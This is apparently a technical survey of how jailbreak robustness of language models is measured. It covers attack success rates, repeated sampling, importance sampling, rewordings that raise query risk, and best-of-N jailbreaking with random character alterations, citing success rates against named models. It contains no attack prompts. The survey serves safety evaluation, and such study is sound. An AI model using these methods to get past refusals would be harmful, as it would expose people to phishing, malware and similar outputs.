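# Counting the distinct harmful outputs a language model can be induced to produce

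## What does a jailbreak success rate count, and what does it leave out?

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as writing a phishing email or malware. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets the model to give the harmful answer anyway. To measure how reliably a model refuses, researchers give it a fixed list of harmful requests and report the share for which it gave at least one harmful answer. This share, called the attack success rate (ASR), is the standard figure in the field.

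Several recent papers find the attack success rate (ASR) too coarse. A model that gives a harmful answer to a request once can have the same ASR as a model that does so constantly, with many different harmful answers. One possible remedy is to count the distinct harmful outputs that testers can get from a model. Whether that is worth doing depends first on what ASR measures.

### Why one request can draw different answers

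A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, some of it objectionable. Developers then train it further, usually by having people or other models compare pairs of responses and making responses like the preferred one more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works this way, as does the newer direct preference optimization, which doesn't need a separate scoring model. When the comparisons favour declining harmful requests, the model acquires what *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls a refusal mechanism, which means it identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out.

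This training shifts the probabilities of the model's responses, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one to add to the text. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that refuses a prompt could therefore have given other responses to the same prompt.

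The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature adjusts before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose only two opening words can follow a harmful request, one that begins a refusal (probability 0.9) and one that begins an answer (probability 0.1). Greedy decoding always picks the word that begins a refusal. Sampling picks the word that begins an answer one time in ten at temperature 1, one time in four at temperature 2, and about one time in eighty at temperature 0.5.

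Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured the effect of repeated sampling on seven openly available models. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten responses at temperature 2, well above ordinary settings. On average, 91.9% of the sampled responses were coherent refusals. Yet for between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten responses was coherent and did not refuse. Some of those responses were harmless, because the test set included innocent prompts that only look suspicious. But for harmful responses too, a modest rate per response becomes a much larger rate per prompt when any one of ten responses is enough.

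Greedy decoding should remove all randomness, but in practice a little remains. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that rerunning the same model on the same prompts reproduced only 12% to 58% of responses exactly, and that 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped. This happened because computers process prompts in batches, and a different batch changes the order in which they add rounded numbers.

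Repeating a request relies on chance to get a different response, whereas a jailbreak in the usual sense changes the request, for example by wrapping it in a story or translating it into another language. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts designed to elicit behaviour that the model would otherwise refuse. In *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), the attacker is given a harmful goal and searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a response meeting that goal, according to a judge. One such prompt is enough to end the search and to count the goal as a success in the success rate.

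### From a request to a score

To test whether a model will write the phishing email, a tester picks the request from a benchmark, a published list that lets different groups test on the same material, and submits it either word for word or in an altered form. Each submission is an attempt. The model returns one response under settings the tester has fixed, such as the decoding rule and the maximum length. A judge, which may be a person, a trained classifier or another language model, then uses the request and the response to decide whether the response is harmful. The tester combines these verdicts into one number. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out these steps formally in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, with particular attention to the last. They found that papers combine verdicts by different methods and often don't make clear which method they used.

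Four benchmarks recur throughout the literature:

- AdvBench, from Zou, Wang and colleagues' *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), supplies 500 harmful instructions, along with 500 harmful strings that an attacker must get the model to reproduce exactly.
- HarmBench supplies 510 harmful behaviours, some of which come with an image or a passage of context, and a trained classifier that serves as judge.
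- JailbreakBench supplies 100 harmful behaviours, 100 harmless ones on the same topics to catch models that refuse too much, a recommended judge and a public archive of attacks with their results.
- StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues' *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), supplies 313 requests in six categories and a judge that grades how useful a response would be to someone with bad intentions.

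AdvBench counts an attack on one of its instructions as successful if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. This rule works for testing whether a safeguard failed, but it doesn't distinguish between different harmful answers to the same instruction. The instructions also repeat topics. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 are about making a bomb, so complying with those requests adds almost five percentage points to a model's attack success rate.

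One entry in the JailbreakBench archive, for a phishing request to Vicuna, an openly available chatbot, contains one prompt, one response and the verdict "jailbroken". It also records that the test used 30 queries in total and took five to reach the jailbreak. It doesn't record whether the other queries produced more phishing emails or, if so, whether those emails resembled the saved one.

The judges' outputs also don't show whether harmful responses differ from one another. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges, each of which returns either a yes-or-no verdict or a score between 0 and 1. Of the four benchmarks' outputs, StrongREJECT's score is the most informative. A refusal scores zero, and any other response scores the average of its ratings for how specific and how convincing it is. Two quite different harmful answers still get the same score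 if they are equally specific and convincing.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the usual formula for the ASR. Suppose there are n requests and K attempts at each. Let h(i, t) be 1 if the judge finds the response to attempt t at request i harmful, and 0 if not. Then

ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxₜ h(i, t)

The maximum over attempts is 1 as soon as a single verdict is 1, and further harmful responses to that request leave it at 1. Replacing the maximum with an average gives the per-attempt rate:

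per-attempt rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ averageₜ h(i, t)

A tester who uses a graded judge must first choose the score at which a response counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues required a score above 0.5, whereas Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, required at least 0.75. The formula also allows a tester to stop trying a request after the first success. That saves money and leaves the ASR unchanged, but nobody can later work out the per-attempt rate from the results.

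Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" (ASR) usually means the fraction of goals that the attacker reached, although it sounds like the fraction of attacks that succeed. Mazeika and colleagues, however, use ASR for a per-attempt rate, the percentage of test cases for a behaviour that draw it out of the model, with one greedy response per test case.

One of these rates can change while the other stays nearly constant. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings, drawing 49 responses per request under each. The per-attempt rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, the chance of a harmful response fell for many requests that had been easy, but more requests went from practically no chance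 to a slight one. Over 49 draws, even a slight chance per draw can add up to a substantial chance of at least one success.

### Two models with the same score

In an invented example, testers give Model A and Model B the same ten requests, with 100 attempts at each, and each model fails on three requests. Counted by request, the jailbreak success rate is 30% for both models, even though Model A gives only one harmful response to each of the three requests and Model B gives 40 to each, which fall into eight kinds.

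| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with at least one harmful response | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| ASR | 30% | 30% |
| Harmful responses | 3 of 1,000 | 120 of 1,000 |
| Per-attempt rate | 0.3% | 12% |
| Distinct harmful outputs | 3 | 24 |

ASR does not show how often each request succeeds. Angell and colleagues use the term query risk for the probability that one response to a given request is harmful. If we take the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and treat attempts as independent, the query risk on each model's three weak requests is 1% for Model A and 40% for Model B. The chance of at least one harmful response in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the query risk. With one attempt per request, the expected ASR would be 0.3% for Model A and 12% for Model B. With ten attempts, it would be about 3% and 30%. The models look alike only because 100 attempts were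 enough for Model A to fail at least once on all three requests. Even that took some luck, since on a rerun Model A would on average fail on about two of the three.

Trying each request only a few times can instead make a vulnerable model look safe. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) defines a "hidden failure" in its StrongREJECT tests as a request that draws no harmful response in the first five attempts but at least one in the next twenty.

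Real models can also differ in ways the ASR misses at both ends of the scale. Kapoor and colleagues tested four openly available models on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, and under greedy decoding all four had an ASR of 0%. They then followed the likeliest alternative continuations of each response and added up the probability of those that a language-model judge found harmful. The average was 0.211 for a Mistral model and 0.004 or less for two Qwen models and a Llama. These are partial sums, since the method discards unlikely continuations, but that probably doesn't explain a fiftyfold gap. With 18 known jailbreak wordings, three of the models reached an ASR of 100%, which again didn't distinguish them. The probabilities still differed, but their sizes and order had changed with the wording. The Mistral model, which had the highest probability on plain requests, was now at 0.78, compared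 with 0.91 for both Qwen models.

The per-attempt success rate doesn't show how many attack routes work. An attack route is a way of asking that draws a harmful response, such as one jailbreak technique or one configuration of it. Suppose the testers of Model B had divided their 100 attempts equally among ten techniques. The 40 harmful responses to a request could have come from four techniques that worked every time, or from all ten working four times in ten. The rate is 40% either way, but a developer who blocks one working technique removes ten of the 40 harmful responses in the first case and only four in the second, where nine other techniques would still work.

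*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) proposes two measures. The first is the difference between the highest attack success rate among an attack's tested configurations and the average rate across them. The second, union coverage, is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded. Union coverage includes successes that a single configuration would miss, but it counts a request on which one configuration succeeded the same as a request on which all of them did.

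The per-attempt success rate also leaves out how varied the harmful outputs are. Model B's 40 phishing emails might include fake bank alerts, fake delivery notices and fake messages from an employer, or they might all be light rewordings of one bank alert. A list of working techniques doesn't distinguish these cases either, because one technique can produce many kinds of email and ten techniques can all produce the same kind.

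The number of kinds of harmful response observed also depends on how often a model produces one, which makes the last row of the table harder to interpret. Model A produced one harmful response per failed request, so it could not show more than one kind for each. With 4,000 attempts per request it would produce about 40, and those could also fall into eight kinds. The gap of 3 against 24 may mean that Model B has a wider range of harmful answers, or only that it failed often enough for its range to become visible.

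Most published criticism of the ASR does not address how many different harmful outputs a model can produce. Angell and colleagues distinguish the inputs that draw harm from the outputs that a model gives to any one input, and argue that testers have neglected the outputs. They then estimate the probability of a harmful output, whatever its content. Nguyen and colleagues also leave out the number of different harmful outputs when they list four quantities that the ASR collapses into one number: how far the model complied, how severe the result is, what resources it took to obtain, and how sensitive it is to configuration.

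"Failure mode" can describe either a route to a harmful output or a kind of harmful output. Kapoor and colleagues use it for routes when they report that two methods of searching for jailbreaks expose "complementary failure modes". Nguyen and colleagues use it for a defect in a judging procedure. From here on, this report uses "failure mode" to mean a class of harmful responses that a stated rule treats as the same. The number of distinct harmful outputs is the number of failure modes found, and an attack route is a way of inducing a harmful response.

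### The argument for counting distinct outputs

With the terms fixed, the case against relying on the ASR runs as follows.

1. For each request, an ASR records only whether at least one attempt within the budget drew a response that the judge found harmful.
2. Models with the same ASR can differ in how often they give harmful responses, in how many attack routes work against them, and in how many distinct harmful outputs they produce.
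3. Other things equal, a model poses more risk when these quantities are higher.
4. Testers can measure the quantities well enough for the differences to mean something.

The attack success rate (ASR) alone understates the risk from models that fail often and in many ways, so testers should also count distinct harmful outputs.

Premise 1 follows from the formula. Premise 2 is true arithmetically, and results from the four models that Kapoor and colleagues tested support it for frequency. Experiments would have to show whether real models with equal ASRs also differ in the variety of their harmful outputs. Premise 3 depends on what happens outside the test. Eight different phishing emails may do more damage than eight copies of one, or hardly any more if the sender needed only one that works. Premise 4 depends on the judge and on the rule for deciding when two responses are the same. A judge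 that mistakes gibberish for a harmful answer distorts this kind of count especially, because gibberish is unlike the other responses and is likely to be counted as a new kind.

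## How often does a model that refuses once comply when asked again?

Suppose a model refuses to write a phishing email, and the user sends the same request again in a new conversation. The model has no memory of the first attempt, so the probability of a harmful response, called the query risk p, is the same as before. Each response is harmless with probability 1 − p, so N responses are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one harmful response in N attempts is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

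If a single attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time (a query risk of 0.001), the chance of at least one success is 9.5% with 100 attempts and 99.995% with 10,000.

The formula also shows how little a tester can conclude from a run of refusals. If p were 3%, 100 attempts would still all produce harmless responses about one time in twenty. So after 100 harmless responses, a tester can rule out only values of p above roughly 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. After 10,000, the limit is about 0.03%.

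All this assumes independent attempts and a fixed p. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the formula may not hold for an attacker who adapts to earlier refusals, or for a set of requests that differ in difficulty. The second exception matters for any attack success rate (ASR), because an ASR averages over requests. If half the requests in a benchmark have a query risk of 0.002 and the other half have none, the average is 0.001, but 10,000 attempts at each request will break only half of them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) work out the general case in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. For any single request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, N. Across a benchmark, the share of unbroken requests can shrink much more slowly, as a power of N, if enough requests have very small risks. An ASR that is still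 rising slowly after thousands of attempts therefore suggests a wide spread of query risks.

### Ten thousand responses to each request

Angell and colleagues measured the effect directly by putting the 313 StrongREJECT requests, with no jailbreak, to five openly available models: two Llama models from Meta, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and the Allen Institute's Olmo-3-7B. Each model responded to each request once under greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1, for a total of more than 15 million sampled responses. They used the StrongREJECT classifier to judge the responses.

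| Model | Requests with a harmful response, greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% is five requests and 74.0% is about 230. The greedy test correctly identified the most and least vulnerable models, but it did not show how far apart the models in the middle were. Phi-4 failed on three requests and Llama-3.1-8B on five, a difference that could easily be chance, yet after 10,000 samples the gap was 47 percentage points.

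One pair of models also changed places: Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but to more after 1,000 samples per request. The formula predicts this if Qwen's risk comes mostly from requests that draw harmful responses fairly often, while Llama's comes from a larger number of requests that each do so rarely. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, also found that safety rankings can change with repeated sampling, using requests that attack software had altered.

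The right-hand column depends heavily on the judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would, over 10,000 responses per request, mark as broken about 63% of requests that drew only harmless responses. The Olmo result is somewhat reassuring. If the judge's errors fell evenly across requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's responses, because a higher rate would have pushed the total above 17.9%. But the other models may phrase their refusals in ways that the judge wrongly flags more often. When Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 responses to each unaltered request, one judging method gave an ASR of 100% and another gave 50%.

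In a smaller experiment, *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sampled 20 responses to each of 876 harmful requests from four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures. Depending on the model, the responses to between 18% and 28% of requests fell into more than one of the categories of refusal, partial help and compliance. Even so, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1 matched the category assigned from many samples 90.3% of the time. One response is therefore usually enough to show how a model typically handles a request, but it gives little evidence of what the model does occasionally. Responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least consistent, perhaps because these requests are less clearly harmful.

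### Estimating a rare risk with fewer samples

Drawing 10,000 responses per request is too expensive for routine testing, and 10,000 is still far too few to measure a risk of one in a million. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, an established technique for estimating the probability of rare events. The tester draws responses from a second model that gives harmful answers more readily, then corrects for the difference between the two models.

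Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives response x to the request, and q(x) the probability that the second model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge finds x harmful and 0 if not. The query risk is the total probability of the harmful responses under the original model:

Q = Σₓ p(x) · h(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

Q = Σₓ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x)

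This second form is the average of [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x) over responses from the second model. The tester can therefore draw k responses x₁, …, xₖ from that model and compute

estimate of Q = (1/k) · Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ)

Each harmful response counts as its weight, p(x) / q(x), instead of as one. The two models' token probabilities give this weight exactly. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true query risk over many repetitions, as long as the second model can produce every harmful response the original can.

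For example, the original model might have only one harmful response to a request, with probability 0.0001, while the second model gives that response half the time. In 500 draws from the second model, about 250 are harmful. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the correct probability. If the tester instead drew 500 responses from the original model, they would see no harmful response about 95% of the time and estimate the risk as zero.

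Angell and colleagues make the second model by changing the original's internal activity as it generates text, to weaken its tendency to refuse. Harmful answers remain rare if the change is slight, but a drastic change produces responses that the original would hardly ever give, and the weights become erratic. They therefore blend the changed model with the original, using a tenth of the requests to find the blend that should give the steadiest estimates.

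For most requests, 1,000 samples from the blend gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, and it could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 samples from the original contained no harmful response, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest risks, where testers need it most.

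An unbiased estimate is correct on average but can still be far off in nearly every run. Suppose the original model has two harmful responses, A and B, each with probability 0.00005, and the second model gives A half the time but B only five times in a million. In 400 runs of 500 draws each, about 399 will miss B and give an estimate of about half the true risk. The remaining run will contain B, which has a weight of 10, and its estimate will be about 200 times too high.

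Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, describe two reasons why this happens with language models. The weight of a response is a product over all its tokens, so small differences between the models compound over a long answer. Also, a search for a model that frequently fails tends to settle on the few failures that are easiest to find. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how varied the harmful outputs are, even though the estimate is a single probability. If the second model misses a whole kind of harmful answer, the estimated risk is usually too low.

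Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples. On StrongREJECT requests from three categories, its estimates differed from those of 10,000 direct samples by 31%, 44% and 129%. The estimates from their own method differed by 14%, 16% and 26%. Their method draws only from the original model, but pauses partway through the responses, copies the beginnings that seem to be heading towards harm, and adjusts the samples' weights to compensate.

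The largest of these errors is a factor of 2.3, which hardly matters when query risks range over many orders of magnitude. In two of the three categories, the second model in Liu and colleagues' test gave harmful responses *less* often than the original did, which suggests poor tuning more than a fault in the reweighting. Another of their results is stronger evidence against Angell and colleagues' method. In a test with toxic stories, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxic after drawing the samples. The error of Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3% to 58%, because its second model had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. The error of Liu and colleagues' own method stayed between 1% and 14%. A developer using Angell and colleagues' method would face the same problem if they later decided that another kind of answer counts as harmful.

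Yang and colleagues have extended such estimates to events as rare as one in a billion. But they used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and they studied events whose true probability they could check, such as particular tokens appearing, rather than harmful answers.

### How wording changes the risk

A query risk applies only to one exact wording. To see how much the wording matters, Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, reword each request 25 times, as different users might type it without trying to get around a safeguard. Grok-3 refused to reword four of the requests, which left 309.

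The rewordings often changed the query risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request, which asked how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the original wording had an estimated risk below one in a million for both Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. The worst of the rewordings, which did little more than swap in near-synonyms, raised it to 19% for Phi-4 and 28% for Llama.

The exact size of such jumps is uncertain. 10,000 direct samples are too few to check a risk of one in a million, and the highest of 25 noisy estimates is probably too high. Some rewordings also softened the request. In one published example, a user who wanted to "trick" a shop into a refund became one who wanted to proceed legally. But direct sampling confirmed that the effect is large. With 100 responses per request on a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the originals and 61% of the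 worst rewordings. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Rephrasing a refused request may be much more likely to make a model comply than repeating it. Best-of-N sampling exploits this by trying altered versions of the request. A developer who measures a low risk with the benchmark's wording therefore has only weak evidence that the risk is low when the same request is worded differently.

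### Predicting the worst request

Developers can't test every wording that users will send, but they can try to predict the highest query risk among many new requests from the risks of a few. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the query risk that only one request in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n,

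log(−log Q(n)) = c − s · log n

where c and s are constants that the tester fits to the ten highest risks in the test set. Suppose one request in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 to 1,000 requests has cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula assumes that every further tenfold increase cuts it by a third again. The worst of 10,000 requests should then have a risk of about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 a risk of about one in 60.

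Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 responses per request and checked each for a telltale keyword. The forecasts of the highest risk in that experiment were off by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

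Angell and colleagues also cite extreme value theory, but their own forecast needs no fitted curve. If F(τ) is the share of tested requests with a query risk of at most τ, then

P(at least one of n new requests has a risk above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of tested requests have a risk above 0.1, for example, the chance that at least one of 100 new requests does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. They used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the other 70% and found a close match. The test was fairly easy because each request had 25 rewordings, so versions of the same request will have landed on both sides of the split, and the method was predicting new wordings more than new subjects. Unlike Jones and colleagues' curve, it also can't predict a risk higher than any in the test set. Both forecasts assume that future requests resemble the tested ones, but an attacker has good reason to choose requests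 that differ from them.

### From a probability to a deployment

Suppose every request to a model has a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful response, and users send a million requests a day. The expected number of harmful responses is 1,000,000 × 0.000001, or one per day. The chance of at least one on a given day is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

On about 37% of days there would be none, on another 37% exactly one, and on 26% two or more, for an average of one a day. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the chance of at least one as equal to the expected number, by approximating 1 − (1 − p)^n as np. The approximation is good when np is small, but when np is 1 it gives 100% instead of 63%. Over three days, or three million requests, the chance of at least one reaches 95%.

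Real requests carry different risks, which Jones and colleagues allow for with the general formula 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the risk for one request. Most people ask for nothing harmful, so the mix of requests matters as much as the number. Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, and a one-in-a-million behaviour would then occur about 2,500 times daily if any message could set it off. If only one message in a thousand were a harmful request that carried this risk, the expected number would be 2.5 a day. StrongREJECT's requests are not a sample of what people send, so they don't show which figure is closer.

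### Larger models

The five models in Angell and colleagues' experiment are small by current standards, and all answer without a separate reasoning stage. Each test consists of one request and one response. The authors attribute these limits to the amount of computing required. They outline how to extend the method to reasoning models and longer conversations, but the method requires access to a model's internal workings, which outside testers don't have for the leading commercial models.

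There is less evidence on those models, and it is less direct. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) took harmless requests that six models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had refused once, and sampled four more responses to each. Depending on the model, 2% to 14% of these requests got a mixture of refusals and answers. Refusals in current models therefore seem fairly stable over a few attempts. However, four samples would usually miss a 1% chance of compliance, and models may treat harmful requests differently.

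*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports roughly 50,000 attempts on each model, using requests altered with one family of fixed disguises. Opus 4.8 gave 80 harmful responses (0.17% of attempts) and Fable 5 gave 17 (0.04%). If each attempt on Opus 4.8 had a 0.17% chance of success, whatever the request, then 1,000 attempts at any one request would have an 82% chance of producing at least one harmful response. But if all 80 harmful responses came from a few requests, most of the others might never produce one.

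Extrapolation is subject to the same uncertainty. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fitted a smooth distribution of risks to 100 attempts per request and predicted the ASR after 1,000 attempts to within 1.7 percentage points on average. Their targets included OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. But *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that so many requests never succeeded in 100 attempts that the smooth distribution no longer fitted, and added a group of requests with no risk. A hundred attempts can't distinguish a risk of zero from a risk of 1% with any confidence, so they can't show whether the ASR will level off, as it would if the risk were zero, or keep rising.

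None of these experiments sent unaltered harmful requests to a leading reasoning model thousands of times, so we don't know how well the 74% figure for Llama-3.1-8B generalizes to such models. They also don't measure how varied the answers are. Angell and colleagues' 10,000 responses per request would be good data for this, but measuring variety would first require a rule for deciding which harmful responses count as the same.

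## What does best-of-N sampling reveal, and what does it miss?

Best-of-N sampling automates the search for a wording that a model will not refuse. Software makes small random changes to the request, such as to its spelling or capitalization, and sends the result to the model. If a judge finds the response harmful, the search stops. Otherwise, the software makes new random changes to the original request and tries again, up to N attempts in total. The changes leave the request readable and do not depend on earlier responses. The attacker therefore needs neither skill nor access to the model's internal workings.

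Hughes, Price and colleagues introduced the method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024). They tried each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times. GPT-4o classified the responses, and people then checked every response it had flagged as harmful. With one attempt at each request in its original wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ASR of 0.6% (one request). With 10,000 altered attempts at each, its ASR was 78% (124 requests), compared with 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The method also worked on image and speech requests, with random changes to features such as the font or the pitch of the voice.

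Hughes and colleagues made 500 attempts at each request and found that the ASR was between 3.5 and 22 times as high when they randomly altered the request as when they repeated it unchanged. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from the model's own sampling, reduced the final ASR by between 0.7 and 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model, so for some models the random alterations almost fully made up for the lost randomness in sampling.

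Newer models have replaced all the models above, so the 78% describes the models of 2024. Feng and colleagues used the same kind of alteration on GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, and reached an ASR of 93% or 89% after 1,000 attempts, depending on the judge. The study of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the previous section used a fixed family of disguises instead of random alterations, so its low failure rates don't show how those models would do against best-of-N sampling.

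### Is each successful alteration a separate weakness?

Two of Hughes and colleagues' findings suggest that successful alterations don't each expose a separate weakness in the model, so a tester can't count them to find out how many ways the model fails.

First, an altered request that drew a harmful response usually failed to draw another when sent again. Hughes and colleagues summarize the repeat success rate as about 20%, but their detailed results give averages of 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. Among the text models, the rate ranged from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

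Hughes and colleagues conclude that the method exploits randomness and does not discover reliably harmful patterns, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Suppose that 99 of every 100 alterations of a request never work and the other works 30% of the time. A random attempt then succeeds 0.3% of the time, but an alteration that has succeeded once will succeed again 30% of the time. If all 100 alterations worked 0.3% of the time, a successful one would succeed again only 0.3% of the time. Many requests in the experiment took hundreds of attempts to break, so repeat rates of 15% to 46% suggest that some alterations are far more likely to work than others, even if few work every time.

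Second, Hughes and colleagues found no clear pattern in which alterations worked. They showed models lists of successful and unsuccessful altered texts, and the models could not describe a difference. With speech, they tried the same 480 alterations on every request, and no alteration worked on more than 4% of the requests. The successful alterations had no visible connection to the subject of the request. A statistical model trained to predict success from the alterations scored at most 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so any pattern was weak.

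It therefore makes more sense to treat best-of-N sampling with a given kind of alteration as a single attack route, even if it finds a hundred successful alterations. The number found depends mostly on how long the tester keeps searching. A developer who blocked one alteration would gain almost nothing, because the next random change would produce another that works.

The difficulty of a request is much more stable. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each took, and the rankings for different models typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order. Two repeat runs on GPT-4o-mini gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.86. Best-of-N sampling is therefore fairly good at showing which requests a model resists, but poor at showing why a particular wording got through.

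### Calculating the ASR for a smaller budget

An ASR after 10,000 attempts is not comparable with one after 100. However, a tester who has stored the verdict on every attempt can calculate the ASR for any smaller budget. Suppose there are M stored attempts at a request, of which k succeeded. The chance that N of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

ASR(N) = 1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

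Here C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts from M, and C(M − k, N) is the number of ways to choose only failures. With two successes in 100 attempts and a budget of ten,

ASR(10) = 1 − C(98, 10) / C(100, 10) = 1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99) ≈ 19%

The ASR for a benchmark is the average of this figure over all requests. Feng and colleagues credit the formula to Chen and colleagues' 2021 work on code-writing models, where a success is a program that works.

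A tester could instead estimate the query risk as k/M, or 2%, and put it into the formula for independent attempts. That gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%, which is slightly too low. The gap widens for larger budgets. With one success in 100 attempts and a budget of 50, the exact formula gives 50% and the shortcut gives 39.5%. The exact formula is unbiased, but it doesn't work for budgets larger than the number of stored attempts, and it gives zero for any request with no recorded success.

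*Depth, Not Breadth* points out that the formula describes an attacker's search only if the attempts differ, which they barely do when the software sends one prompt 100 times to a model with almost no randomness.

### How fast the ASR rises

To predict the ASR for budgets larger than they have tested, researchers need a rule for how it grows. Hughes and colleagues found that this one fitted most of their results well:

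−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimated ASR was 41% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 78% after 10,000. The negative logarithms of these figures are 0.89, 0.46 and 0.25. Each tenfold increase in attempts nearly halves the negative logarithm, which corresponds to a b of about 0.28. A relationship in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor is called a power law.

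Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the ASR after 7,200 or 10,000. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models with the highest final ASRs. One cause was that the method assigned zero chance of success to any request that had survived the first 1,000 attempts. Assigning these requests a small chance instead reduced the error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.3 points to 0.9, but it produced forecasts that were 32 and 26 points too high for two models tested with images. The forecast depends on the risks of the requests that have survived so far, and the test provides the least information about those requests.

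Feng and colleagues derive a power law of this kind from the differences between requests that the previous section described. Let p be the chance that one randomly altered attempt at a request succeeds. They assume that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests with a given p is then proportional to

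p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1)

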